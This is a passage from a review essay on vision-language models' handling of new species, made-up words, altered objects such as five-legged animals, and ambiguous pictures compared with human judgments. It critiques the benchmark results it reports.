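The scores in the top rows are weak evidence of how well models learn new categories, because a model can tell the new frog from a turtle just by recognizing that it is a frog, and it has seen many frogs. Only the comparison within a genus requires the model to learn what distinguishes the new species, and there the two leading models get about one answer in four wrong. This resembles the results with withheld names, where models did better with general words such as "bird" than with specific ones such as "zebra".

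Step-by-step reasoning also helped least where the differences were finest. The researchers had models propose distinguishing features, check each against the examples, and apply the best one. On the artificial animals, this raised Qwen3-VL 32B's score from 0.551 to 0.693. On the new species, its score rose from 0.961 to 0.992 within a phylum but only from 0.722 to 0.723 within a genus. In one successful case, a model picked out a barbel, a whisker-like feeler near the mouth, which the other species lacked. But language narrows the possible meanings mainly where people already have words for the features that matter, and the features that separate a new species from its nearest relatives often have no common name. The researchers therefore had the models mark parts of the photograph instead of describing them, but that didn't help within a genus either.

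A perfect score may not be possible. The researchers left out species that nobody can tell apart by their appearance, but they don't guarantee that one positive and three negative examples are enough to classify every test picture. The species may also not be entirely new to the models. Gemini 4 Argon came out in 2026, so it could have trained on web articles from 2025 that described some of them. Seeing a few such articles would be expected to raise a model's scores, though, and the scores within a genus are still low.

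### Whether a model can tell that a species is unknown to it

Field biologists also need to know when a model can't identify a species. In *TerraIncognita*, Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues (2025) tested this on insects. They combined photographs of 100 species from the wildlife site iNaturalist with photographs of 100 rare and possibly undescribed species, which an entomologist's team had collected mainly in Ecuador, Brazil and Panama. They asked 12 models for each insect's order, family, genus and species, and told them to answer "Unknown" when uncertain.

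The models correctly abstained on 55% to 88% of the photographs of rare insects, but the models that did best also abstained on almost everything else.

| Model | Gave a species for the iNaturalist insects | Abstained correctly on the rare insects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61.0% | 55.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.0% | 67.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.0% | 58.7% |
| o3 | 31.5% | 80.2% |
| Grok 2 Vision | 1.0% | 87.8% |
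| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0% | 87.8% |

Claude 3 Opus never named a species for an iNaturalist insect. It scored 87.8% on the rare insects, as did two other models, which is probably what any model would get by always answering "Unknown". The score is presumably below 100% because experts had identified 12 of the 100 rare insects to species. Gemini 2.5 Flash named a species for 40.0% of the iNaturalist insects and wrongly did so for 41.3% of the rare ones, which suggests that it could hardly tell the two groups apart. GPT-4.1 did somewhat better, naming a species for 61.0% of the iNaturalist insects and wrongly for 44.7% of the rare ones.

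The test also counts any species name as correct behaviour for an iNaturalist insect, even if it is the wrong species. The names were nearly always wrong. The best model's F1 score for species was 3 out of 100, and GPT-4.1's was 0, although it named a species more often than any other model. So the models mostly couldn't identify even the insects that the benchmark treats as known, and "Unknown" would often have been the more accurate answer. The results are a better measure of each model's tendency to abstain than of its ability to distinguish insects it can identify from those it can't.

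Chiranjeevi and colleagues define a "novel" species in a footnote as one with few or no labelled pictures in the training data, so an entomologist might be able to name many of them. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current leading systems may be better at judging when to abstain.

*DeepTaxon* (2026) turns the question into a search, which makes it easier to check. Its system retrieves pictures of the most likely species from a database, compares them with the photograph, and counts the species as new if and only if the database holds too little evidence to identify it. This gives a definite answer without anyone labelling which species are new, but "new" then means "missing from this database", much as names can be missing from CLIP's lists. *Open-Insect* compared 38 ways of detecting species that a classifier never saw in training, and found that simple methods applied after training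 remain a strong baseline.

### Made-up words with no fixed answer

In all these tests, someone had settled the right answers beforehand. Taxonomists had decided what belongs to each new species, and Ogata and colleagues had chosen the attribute that made something a positive case. The tests therefore can't show what a model does with a word whose limits nobody has fixed. *Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this by using people's judgments as the standard.

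The dataset has 19,176 pictures of 90 objects, each given a nonce word, or made-up name. Thirty are familiar things, such as a chair renamed "blomwich". Another 30 are combinations, such as a cross between a boar and a toaster or a lion with feathers, and the last 30 are entirely invented. Each object is changed in 11 ways, in up to 20 steps, with each step applied to the result of the one before. Some changes, such as noise or a shift in colour, affect only the surface or the image. Others add parts, remove parts or deform the shape.

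In the main comparison, people and models saw an object with its made-up name next to a changed version of the object, and rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have that name. Thirty people rated 800 pairs, with three ratings per pair. The models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Qwen2-VL, Idefics3 and Molmo2.

People and models ranked the kinds of change similarly. Adding or removing parts lowered the ratings most, followed by deforming the shape and making the drawing cruder. Changes of colour or background mattered much less, which fits the shape bias. The rank correlation between people's average ratings and a model's ranged from 0.74 for Idefics3 to 0.92 for GPT-4o mini. But this measure compares only the order of the ratings. If people rated three versions 6, 4 and 2 and a model rated them 7, 6 and 5, the correlation would be perfect,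 even though only the model accepted all three.

The models accepted much more than people did. By the tenth step of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating had fallen below 3, meaning they somewhat disagreed with using the name, while most of the models' ratings were still between 4 and 6. By the last step, people rated invented objects two points lower on average than familiar ones, while the models rated both nearly the same.

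Tür and colleagues connect this difference to psychological essentialism, the theory that people think of established categories as having a hidden nature that survives changes in appearance. A simpler possibility is that people are cautious about extending the word "dax" because they have seen only one and don't know how much daxes vary. They have seen hundreds of chairs and know how much chairs vary, so a chair with missing parts is still plausibly a chair. On either explanation, people's judgments depend on how much they know about a category, while these models' judgments mostly don't.

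Some of the over-extension may come from a general tendency to agree. Tür and colleagues checked this with Qwen2-VL on 1,000 pairs of completely different objects, where the answer should clearly be no. Its most common rating was 3, but it gave a 6 in 30% of cases. The people in the study saw five pairs of this kind as attention checks, and none of them failed one. Qwen2-VL's high ratings are therefore weak evidence about how it understands the new words. The researchers didn't run this check on the other four models, which may be less inclined to agree.

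The models also belong to an older generation. On the Gavagai Benchmark, newer open models of about the same size as the three here scored between 0.52 and 0.56 even with the hint, barely above chance, while GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 4 Argon scored around 0.9. The over-extension might therefore be much smaller in current systems. Errors in the pictures matter less for comparing people with models, because both judged the same pictures. In a sample of 100 pairs with the more elaborate changes, 18 had faults such as an unwanted extra part.

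In another test, the models had to supply a name themselves. They saw the object with its made-up name among four other captioned pictures, then completed the caption of the changed version. They used the made-up word least for familiar things, and GPT-4o mini was especially likely to use the ordinary name. Tür and colleagues compare this to mutual exclusivity. It is weak evidence of a failure to learn, though, because the task was to give the best description of the picture, and "chair" describes a chair better than "blomwich" does. Models could also rate a name highly without using it. The correlation between how often a model used the made-up names and how highly it rated them was 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 0.29 for GPT-4o mini.

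The changed objects in this study come closer to Waismann's cases than anything in the Gavagai Benchmark. Nobody had used "dax" for a dax with half its parts missing, and inspecting the object more closely wouldn't show whether the word applies. A model that accepts it when people don't is using the word differently from them, not making a mistake about the object, but this can still cause trouble if someone asks it to fetch the dax. The average ratings make people's judgments look more definite than they are. An average of 4 may mean that all three people chose the middle of the scale, or that they gave ratings of 1, 4 and 7 and so disagreed about whether the thing was a dax at all.

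## Familiar objects with altered parts

Tür and colleagues removed parts of a "dax" to test whether the name still applied. With familiar objects, a model may not even detect the change. Most people shown a puma with five legs would see the extra leg and probably decide that it is still a puma, though an odd one. A model that answers "a puma, with four legs" gives the same name without deciding whether a five-legged animal is a puma. Similarly, someone who failed to notice that Waismann's cat had grown gigantic would have no reason to hesitate over calling it a cat. The right name for an altered object is therefore weak evidence about how a model handles unforeseen cases, unless the model also detected the alteration.

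### Counting the legs of a five-legged puma

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered well-known things and asked models to count the altered part, using neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" For the animals, they had one model list 100 common species and an image generator draw each from the side, then add a leg. They kept the 91 pictures in which the extra leg was clear, 23 of three-legged birds and 68 of five-legged mammals. They also used image generators to alter logos on cars and shoes, and wrote programs to draw flags, game boards, optical illusions and grids.

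The five models, all from 2025, were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They made no mistakes on 66 unaltered pictures. On the altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the usual fact, such as a puma having four legs.

| Subject | Change | Correct | Matched the usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One leg added | 2.1% | 94.1% |
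| Logos | Stripe, circle or other element changed | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions | Original, or altered to reverse the answer | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.4% | 43.5% |

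The average overstates how well the models did. The illusions came with yes-or-no questions, which a model can get half right by guessing, and half of those pictures were the original illusions. Without the illusion questions, the average is 11.4%.

Vo and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions about the other subjects, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" All five models scored 100% on the originals and averaged 25.11% on the altered versions. The correct answer was "yes" for every original and "no" for every altered picture, so a model that always agreed would score 100% and 0%. The counting questions don't have this weakness, so they are better evidence of whether models notice the changes, even though the yes-or-no questions look like a more direct test.

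The pictures were clear enough for people to count the legs. In a test with 78 people, those who saw an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 93.75% of the time. Those who saw it for only a fifth of a second were correct 50% of the time and gave the usual number 34% of the time. So people also fall back on what they expect when they don't have enough time to look.

### Expectation or poor sight

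The models' failure has two possible explanations. An expectation from language ("pumas have four legs") may override what the picture shows. Or the image features may not encode the fifth leg, so the model falls back on the usual number. Counting wrong answers can't distinguish these explanations, since both lead to the answer "four".

One way to separate the effect of expectation from a failure to see detail is to change the words and leave the picture alone. When Vo and colleagues printed the subject's name above each picture, such as "Ebbinghaus illusion", average accuracy fell by 4.5 points. Putting the name in the question also lowered accuracy, to a similar degree, in the two models they tested. For o4-mini, accuracy on chess pieces fell from 44% to 16%. The detail in the pictures was the same, so the name must have strengthened the expectation. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge,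 or to check their answers, raised accuracy by only two or three points.

In a stronger version of this experiment, Vo and colleagues tried to weaken the expectation as far as possible. They showed two models a labelled normal animal and a labelled five-legged one, said the labels had been verified, and hinted that the animal in question had an unusual number of legs.

| Model | Correct, no help | Correct, examples and hint | Usual answer, no help | Usual answer, examples and hint |
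|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9.5% | 60.8% | 79.7% | 30.4% |
| o4-mini | 0.2% | 8.3% | 97.3% | 13.0% |

GPT-4.1 could evidently detect the extra leg in many pictures where it had answered "four". o4-mini also mostly stopped giving the expected answer, but about 79% of its answers were then some other wrong number. That model, at least, also couldn't count the legs, a problem that its expected answers had obscured.

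Removing the background also gives a mixture of correct answers and other errors. Average accuracy across the seven subjects rose by 21.09 points, to 38.14%, and the share of usual answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. Vo and colleagues conclude that the background prompts the models to give the usual answer. That seems right but incomplete, because correct answers replaced only about half of the usual answers that disappeared. Other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%. Removing the background may also help by showing the model where to look.

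### Looking inside the models

Vo and colleagues tested whether image features contain information about the fifth leg, using a small version of LLaVA-OneVision whose language component has only 0.5 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal vectors to separate four-legged from five-legged mammals. The classifiers were right 95% of the time using the image encoder's output and 89% of the time using the last layer of the language component. The full model still answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals.

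This is the most direct evidence that the model encodes the detail but doesn't use it, though it has a weakness. An image generator added the fifth leg to the pictures, so the classifier may have learned to detect traces of editing instead of legs. The team's control avoids this problem by using plain drawings of four or five rectangles, and the classifier was almost perfect on those too. But the full model was right on only about 66% of the rectangle drawings. Nobody expects rectangles to come in fours, so the model counted poorly even without an expectation like the one about animals' legs.

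The evidence for colour is cleaner. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) gave ten models pictures of familiar objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana. Sometimes a model favoured the visible colour, and sometimes the usual one. If poor sight caused the failures, the model's internal state should represent blue more weakly when it favoured yellow. They measured how far the model's internal state for the blue banana was from its state for a yellow one. Depending on the model, the average distance when it favoured the visible colour was 0.81 to 1.20 times the average when it favoured the usual one. Classifiers could also read the colour from early layers about equally well in both cases.

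Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models encode what is in the image well but fail to use it in their answers, which is convincing for colour. They add that the gap between the two candidate words' scores in the final layer predicts which models succeed, but this nearly restates the result, because a model's answer is whichever word scores highest there. Their tests covered colour and size, so the results don't show that a model encodes a fifth leg as reliably as blue skin.

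Moondream, a 2-billion-parameter model trained to point at things, counts by giving the coordinates of each item it finds. It got 74% of Vo and colleagues' altered animals right, while the five much larger commercial models got 2%. The largest version of Molmo, a model family also trained to point, got 90% of the animal questions right when it did point. These models' image features must therefore contain information about the extra leg. Asking the commercial models to locate each leg before counting raised their accuracy by less than a percentage point, so the ability seems to come from training rather than instructions.

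Some of the pull toward the expected answer comes from the picture itself rather than from language or stored facts. Vo and colleagues invented the patterned grids for their test, so no caption could have taught the models what to expect. When the models miscounted the odd cell, 56% of their wrong answers fitted the pattern of the surrounding cells. Language also strengthens expectations, as the added names show.

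### When the picture wins

Other experiments found the opposite failure, in which an altered picture led models to get a general fact wrong. For *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues changed the hue of objects in pictures but kept their texture and shading. Nooralahzadeh's team later used the same pictures. The 2025 study tested three models with 7 billion parameters each. Asked "What color is this strawberry?" about a blue one, the models were right 82% to 84% of the time, nearly as often as with normal pictures. Many of the remaining errors confused similar shades, such as gold and orange. Asked "What color are most strawberries?" with the same blue strawberry in view, they were right only 38% to 47% of the time, compared with 84% to 87% with a normal one.

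Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, studied what makes a model answer from the picture or from stored knowledge, using five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters. They switched off a small group of attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the input. With fewer than 5% of the heads off, 68% to 96% of answers about an object's usual colour changed to the colour in the picture, while at most 7.5% of answers about the visible colour changed. So these models answer from the picture by default, and answering from stored knowledge depends on a few extra components.

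This seems to contradict the results with the puma. Part of the explanation is that Lietzow and colleagues kept only the pictures on which a model answered both kinds of question correctly. That makes sense for tracing the mechanism, but it leaves out every case in which the model answered from expectation instead of from the picture. The rest is probably due to the difference between colours and counts, since blue covers the whole strawberry, while a fifth leg is one thin shape among several similar ones.

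A small calculation shows how the same way of weighing evidence could produce both failures. Suppose that a system expects one puma in 10,000 to have five legs, and that what it extracts from a picture is 100 times as likely with five legs as with four. The odds are then

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 100 = \frac{1}{100}$$

or 100 to 1 in favour of four. If it had a better look, and the evidence were a million times as likely with five legs, the odds would be 100 to 1 in favour of five. Answering "four" on weak evidence is a sensible policy for ordinary photographs, where an apparent fifth leg is usually a tail or another animal. It goes wrong on pictures made to defeat it. The people who had a fifth of a second to look may have been doing something similar.

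On this account the two readings are compatible, since a model answers from expectation when the detail has too little influence on its answer. Some independent evidence supports this idea. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested six vision-language models on pictures and texts that pointed to different answers. The models leaned towards the more reliable source, but they adjusted how much they relied on each source by only 11% to 82% as much as an ideal observer would, and many answers copied the text. However, the conflicting text was part of the input, whereas the models learned in training that pumas have four legs.

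### Lionesses and three-legged cats

Edited pictures may be strange in ways their makers didn't intend, so photographs of real exceptions are a useful check. *VISaGE* (Frank and Allaway, 2025) collected 1,601 of them, including lionesses and three-legged cats, to study generics, which are sentences such as "lions have manes" that stay true despite exceptions. A model should answer yes to "Do lions have manes?" whatever the picture shows, but no to "Does this lion have a mane?" when the picture shows a lioness.

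Frank and Allaway tested 11 open models. A photograph of an exception lowered accuracy on the general question, much as the blue strawberry had. Most models were also worse at describing an exception than a typical animal, though four did better on the exceptions. Asking about "this lioness" instead of "this lion" made little difference. They found that the picture interfered with general knowledge more than general knowledge interfered with describing the picture.

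This matters for Waismann's cases because a person who hesitates over the giant cat has to keep in mind both what cats are usually like and what this animal is like. In these models, one often replaces the other. Lionesses are a mild test, though, because Frank and Allaway found the photographs by searching for the exception's name. People had therefore already noticed, named and photographed all of these exceptions, and some of the pictures may well have been in the training data.

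### Larger and newer models

Larger versions of two models failed less often on colour, as the reduction view predicts. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL2 favoured the visible colour in 58% of pictures, and the 26-billion version did so in 87%. For Qwen2-VL, the share rose from 75% with 7 billion parameters to 96% with 72 billion.

Counting showed the opposite pattern. Vo and colleagues compared small and large versions of two open model families. The larger versions gave the usual answer more often (68% against 53% for Qwen2.5-VL, 72% against 59% for Pixtral) but were not clearly more accurate. Two pairs are not many, but the result is what we would expect under the relocation view, since a model that has learned more facts about ordinary things has more that can mislead it. The success of the tiny pointing models suggests that the remedy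 is a different kind of training rather than more of the same.

Newer models have improved unevenly. GPT-5 scored 30.7% overall, compared with 17% for the five earlier models, but most of the gain came from chess pieces, where it scored 85%. It scored only 4.8% on animals. Grok 4 scored 17.7% overall.

For models from 2026, the evidence comes from *DecoyCount* (2026), which compares ordinary counting with counting in pictures that contain a trap. GPT-6 Astra, one of the leading models of that autumn, averaged 43.1% on the trap pictures over three runs. The model that did best on CountQA, an ordinary counting test, scored 84.0% there and 43.2% on the trap pictures. When a cue named the trap, its score rose to 65.3%, recovering a little over half of the loss. So a leading model can often find the detail once it is told to look for it, but it still fails on many pictures.

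Every model in the comparison scored 41 to 54 points lower on the trap pictures than on CountQA, which tests ordinary counting. Each extra point on CountQA went with only about 1.1 extra points on the trap pictures, so the gap was almost as wide for the strongest counters as for the weakest. The failure has therefore become smaller since 2025 but has not gone away. The size of the improvement is hard to judge, because the two tests use different pictures and both were designed to mislead.

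In nearly all these experiments, the altered object keeps its original name. Vo and colleagues rejected pictures that seemed debatable. They criticise another benchmark for showing a horse with humps and asking which animal in the image stores fat in its humps, because a horse with humps is arguably no longer a horse. A model could notice the humps and still face a question that the benchmark's answer key should not have treated as settled.

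## Ambiguous and borderline pictures compared with human judgments

Test makers usually discard ambiguous pictures, such as a horse with humps, because competent speakers could disagree about what to call them. To test models on such pictures, researchers show each one to many people, record how their answers divide, and check whether a model's answers divide in the same way.

### Why people disagree about a picture

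People give different names to the same picture for several reasons. Sometimes the picture doesn't show enough detail. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, are only 32 pixels wide, and people sometimes mistake a deer for a horse. A sharper photograph would show that it is a deer. But even a sharp drawing can be ambiguous. In the duck-rabbit drawing, the same lines can be a duck's bill or a rabbit's ears.

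Categories may also overlap. One person may call a seat a chair and another a sofa, and neither is wrong. Or a word may have no sharp boundary, so people who agree that there are twenty apples can still disagree about whether that is "many".

The sensible answer depends on why the picture is ambiguous. With a blurred photograph, a model should say that it can't tell. With the seat, any of the common names will do. With a vessel halfway between a cup and a bowl, "something between a cup and a bowl" would be better than "I can't tell", which wrongly suggests that a closer look would help.

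When categories overlap or a word is vague, the main evidence about which name is right is how speakers use the words. The full spread of their answers is therefore a better target than a single label. If 40% of people call an object a bowl, labeling it only "cup" treats them as mistaken. But if 30% of people take a deer in a blurred photograph for a horse, the spread only shows that the picture is hard for people, and a model that sees better than they do has no reason to copy it.

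### Measuring the fit

Suppose that 60% of people call a seat a chair, 30% a sofa and 10% an armchair. The entropy of these shares measures how widely the answers spread:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

It is 0 when everyone agrees and about 1.30 here. But a model that answered "sofa" 60% of the time and "chair" 30% would have the same entropy, so the comparison has to go name by name. The Jensen–Shannon divergence does this. If $h$ stands for people's shares and $m$ for the model's, it is the entropy of the two averaged together minus the average of their entropies:

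$$D(h, m) = H\left(\frac{h+m}{2}\right) - \frac{H(h) + H(m)}{2}$$

It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when people and the model have no names in common.

| Model's answers | Divergence from people | Accuracy if only "chair" counts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% chair, 30% sofa, 10% armchair | 0 | 60% |
| 50% chair, 50% sofa | 0.07 | 50% |
| Always "chair" | 0.24 | 100% |
| Always "sofa" | 0.49 | 0% |
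| Always "furniture" | 1 | 0% |

Unlike accuracy, the divergence favours the model that varies as people do.

The human shares also need to come from enough people. If 60% of all speakers would say "chair", the share in a sample of 35 people will typically be off by about 8 points. In a sample of three, the share can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

### Names for objects

Testoni, Sprott and Pezzelle (2024), in *Naming, Describing, and Quantifying Visual Objects in Humans and LLMs*, applied this divergence to ManyNames, a dataset in which people named an object marked with a red box in a photograph. Each object has about 35 answers, and more than 90% received more than one name. The researchers tested 2,100 objects, with about 74,000 human answers in total, and drew ten answers per object from each of three generative models. They inverted the divergence so that higher scores are better. The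 best model, LLaVA, scored about 0.5.

It is hard to know how good that is. If the inverted score is one minus the divergence, the model that always says "chair" in the example above would get 0.76. The comparison doesn't include a model that always gives the most common human name, or a second group of people, so it shows that LLaVA fits people better than the other two models but not whether it reproduces the variety in their answers. The researchers also drew answers with a setting that exaggerates a model's preferences, turning a 60–40 split between one-word names into about 69–31. They report that other settings made little difference overall.

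The study also used 64 pictures of strange objects made for experiments on word learning. When asked what they would call one of these, people gave answers such as "a plastic object with red stuff on top". The objects have no established names, so they are the study's closest match to Waismann's cases. But the study compared people's and models' answers only on how often they mentioned colour or texture. LLaVA's correlation with people was about 0.5 for colour, and no model had a significant correlation for texture. The models were also answering a different question, "What do you see in the image?", so the results are weak evidence of how they would name something new.

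Rosch found that people usually name things at a middle level of specificity, which she called basic. They call a dog a "dog" rather than an "animal" or a "Dalmatian". In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) asked two models to describe, in as few words as possible, the main subject of 28,250 photographs, 50 from each of 565 basic categories. Llama 3.2 Vision used the basic name in 60% of its answers and Molmo in 52%.

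No people named these photographs. Sawyer and colleagues judged the models to be like people because both rates exceeded 50%, a threshold based on the idea that the basic name is the most frequent one. The remaining answers could be more general names, more specific ones, synonyms or errors, since the test only checked whether the answer contained the category's name. The models also used basic names less when told to answer as an expert (54% for Llama), as human experts do in their own field. Part of this drop may come from answers being cut off, because they were limited to 30 tokens and the expert prompt led the models to use some of those to introduce themselves. The study suggests that models pick up people's habits of naming clear cases, but it doesn't test unclear ones.

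### Names for colours

Colours are a better test of vagueness because they vary continuously and every language divides them somewhere. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) asked six models to name 330 standard colour chips in one word each. The models agreed with people on 83% to 100% of the 111 chips that earlier studies had found to be clear examples of their colours, and on 64% to 83% of all 330.

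The study collected no new human judgments. For the full set, it compared the models with two computer models of how people name colours. It accepted only one name per chip, so some of the lower agreement on the full set may come from chips whose names people disagree on with one another.

In a larger experiment, Gomez-Villa and colleagues showed the models 957 colours and collected 100 answers for each. The models varied greatly in consistency. GLM4.1V had 24 colour names that it gave to at least one colour all 100 times, while Qwen2.5 had two. Each model ran at its own default level of randomness, which may explain part of the difference. The data could be used to compare how much a model's answers vary with how much people's do, but the study used them to measure the models' consistency, so it doesn't show whether GLM4.1V is consistent on the same colours as people.

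The models' categories resemble people's in overall shape. The models applied "green" to a wide range of hues and "yellow" to a narrow one, and *Perceptual Asymmetry Between Hue Categories* (2026) found the same in people. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026), contrastive models and people matched 100 words to positions on a colour board, and they agreed well on foods and plants. Both results concern where a category lies and how wide it is, so a model could match people on these and still switch abruptly from "green" to "blue" where people change over gradually.

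### "Few" and "many"

*VAQUUM* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2025) tested vague quantity words on 1,089 photographs, each showing between 2 and 100 things of one kind. Each of 203 native English speakers saw 100 photographs with a statement such as "There are many horses in the image" and rated its accuracy with a slider. The statements used "few", "a few", "some", "many", "a lot of" or no quantity word. This gave 20,300 ratings, or about three for each combination of photograph and statement.

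As the number of objects rose, people rated "many" and "a lot of" higher and "few" and "a few" lower. But the number of objects, the area they covered and their usual size, together with differences between raters and between kinds of object, explained only half of the variation in the ratings. Context probably matters too, as Wong and colleagues point out that twenty people at a conference may not seem like many, while twenty toddlers might.

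They tested five generative models in three ways. First they asked about the amount of the thing and measured how probable each of six statements was as the model's answer. Then they asked the models to rate each statement from 0 to 100, and finally to choose the most accurate one. The table shows how closely the results of the first and last methods correlated with people's ratings.

| Model | "few", probability | "many", probability | "few", multiple choice | "many", multiple choice |
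|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Molmo | 0.16 | −0.17 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

With the first method, LLaVA-OneVision's correlations ranged from 0.22 for "some" to 0.54 for "a lot of". The two LLaVA models' probabilities changed gradually with the number of things, much as people's ratings did. But the resemblance depended on the wording, and for most models it disappeared when the question didn't mention the amount.

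When asked for a rating, the LLaVA models and Molmo nearly always answered at one end of the scale, and their ratings were unrelated to the probabilities. Wong and colleagues note that the probabilities reflect a model's initial training on text, while giving ratings depends on later training to follow instructions, which other studies have found can make models' probabilities less reliable. So a model may have learned from text that "many" applies by degrees and still treat it as yes-or-no when asked for a rating.

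With only three ratings per combination, the study can't show whether models reproduce disagreement between people. Wong and colleagues averaged the ratings and acknowledge that this may hide meaningful variation.

On a similar task, Testoni and colleagues found a correlation close to zero between models' choices and people's. They used 850 artificial scenes with 17 different proportions of animals to other objects and had each model pick one of nine answers, from "none" to "all". Each model mostly gave the same one or two answers whatever the scene showed ("many" for FROMAGe, "some" for LLaVA, "none" or "all" for BLIP-2). Testoni and colleagues attribute this to poor counting. But people had answered "How many of the objects are animals?", which asks about a proportion, while the models had to say how many animals there were. This difference matters for words like "most", so the result probably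 understates how well the models can match people.

### Morphs and two-way pictures

The most direct test of a vague boundary would repeat Labov's experiment with cups and bowls. No one seems to have published this test on a current vision-language model. Researchers could easily draw vessels that change in small steps from cup to bowl, ask several dozen people to name each one, and sample the same number of answers from a model.

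Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, come close to this design, but with animals and with image classifiers that have no language component. They had an image generator blend the text vectors for "a duck" and "a rabbit" in five proportions and made 300 pictures. People had to call each picture a duck or a rabbit. Hu and colleagues then fitted a curve to the share of "rabbit" answers:

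$$P(\text{rabbit}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\alpha - c)}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the proportion of rabbit in the blend, $c$ is the point where the answers split evenly, and $\beta$ is how sharply they switch. If $c$ is 0.5, a picture with 60% rabbit gets 73% "rabbit" answers when $\beta$ is 10, and 95% when $\beta$ is 30.

Without any influence from language, most of the eight classifiers switched more sharply than people did and began answering "rabbit" at a lower proportion of rabbit. A blend of elephant and rabbit gave a broadly similar pattern. People switched closer to the midpoint of the blend, but that doesn't make them more accurate, because the midpoint depends on how CLIP arranges the words.

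Two-way pictures such as the duck-rabbit show how a model handles an image with two good answers. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (2024) tested twelve models and found that most preferred one reading of a picture over the other. Models trained on the same image data often preferred different readings, which suggests that the language component has a large influence on the choice.

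Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, found that some things influence models much as they influence people. They tested five models from the LLaVA family on the duck-rabbit and, since the models might have memorised that picture, on 50 newly generated pictures that can also be seen in two ways. The models favoured the duck at first and the rabbit after a slight rotation. A red circle drawn near the rabbit's mouth or the duck's beak shifted answers towards that animal, roughly matching where people look when they see each one. Adding "It's Easter" to the question made "rabbit" more likely, as it does with people. The same hints had almost no effect on pictures that showed only the other animal, so the words mainly affected the choice between readings the picture allowed.

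In the main model Takatsuki and colleagues analysed, answers that named more than one animal had only about 10% of the probability, even when the two readings were equally balanced. When a picture contained a duck and a rabbit side by side, such answers had at least 98%. The researchers compare the model's preference for naming one animal to human perception, since people see only one of the animals at a time. But a person who has seen both can say that the drawing works either way, and the models rarely did so by default. We also can't learn much from a single definite answer about how the probability is spread. If "duck" and "rabbit" are equally probable, asking the model repeatedly will produce both answers, as asking a group of people would.

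*Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (Agate, 2026) investigates where in a model the choice between two readings of a picture happens. The study collected 40 captions from one LLaVA model for each of 83 pictures that can be seen in two ways. For ten of the pictures, nearly all the captions did not favor either reading. For example, they described "a wireframe drawing of a cube" without saying whether the viewer was above or below it. When the prompt offered the two readings and asked the model to choose, it picked one for all ten pictures. Its choices split about evenly for three of them, all cubes, and favored one reading at least 70% of the time for the other seven.

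Agate then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal vectors into separate features, to look for each reading in the image encoder's output. Features for both readings were active in 50 of the 69 pictures he could test, and he concludes that the language component determines the reading. But his threshold for "active" was low. He set it at the median level for pictures that clearly show the other reading, so half of those pictures would also pass. If ambiguous pictures were no different, about 35 of the 69 would show both readings. The result for the duck-rabbit pictures (12 of 12) is well above that rate, but the result for the drawing that can be a vase or two faces (7 of 16) is not. His evidence also comes from a single model.

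The change of prompt shows, whatever the threshold, that a question with two options can turn a noncommittal description into a definite choice. Zero-shot classification from a list of names always requires such a choice.

### Whether models can tell that a case is unclear

A model could still be useful on borderline pictures if its uncertainty rose where people disagree. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, tested this with eight image classifiers that have no language component, which makes the study a useful baseline. They used 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, each labelled by 51 people, and 3,572 photographs of faces, where up to 10 people had each chosen one of eight emotions.

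People's disagreement about a picture, measured by the entropy of their answers, correlated with each classifier's uncertainty. The rank correlations were 0.24 to 0.35 for the photographs of objects and 0.41 to 0.55 for the faces. All eight classifiers gave the same answer for 50.4% of the object photographs and 33.5% of the faces, even though people had disagreed about them.

The figure of 50.4% sounds worse than it is, because a photograph counted as disputed if even one of 51 people disagreed with the rest. If each person had a 1% chance of making a mistake, 51 people would be unanimous on only 60% of the photographs, while eight classifiers with the same error rate would be unanimous on 92%. The classifiers were wrong on only 8 of the 5,044 disputed object photographs on which they agreed. Many of the human disagreements were probably caused by slips or tiny pictures, and a model is no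 worse for being confident on those photographs.

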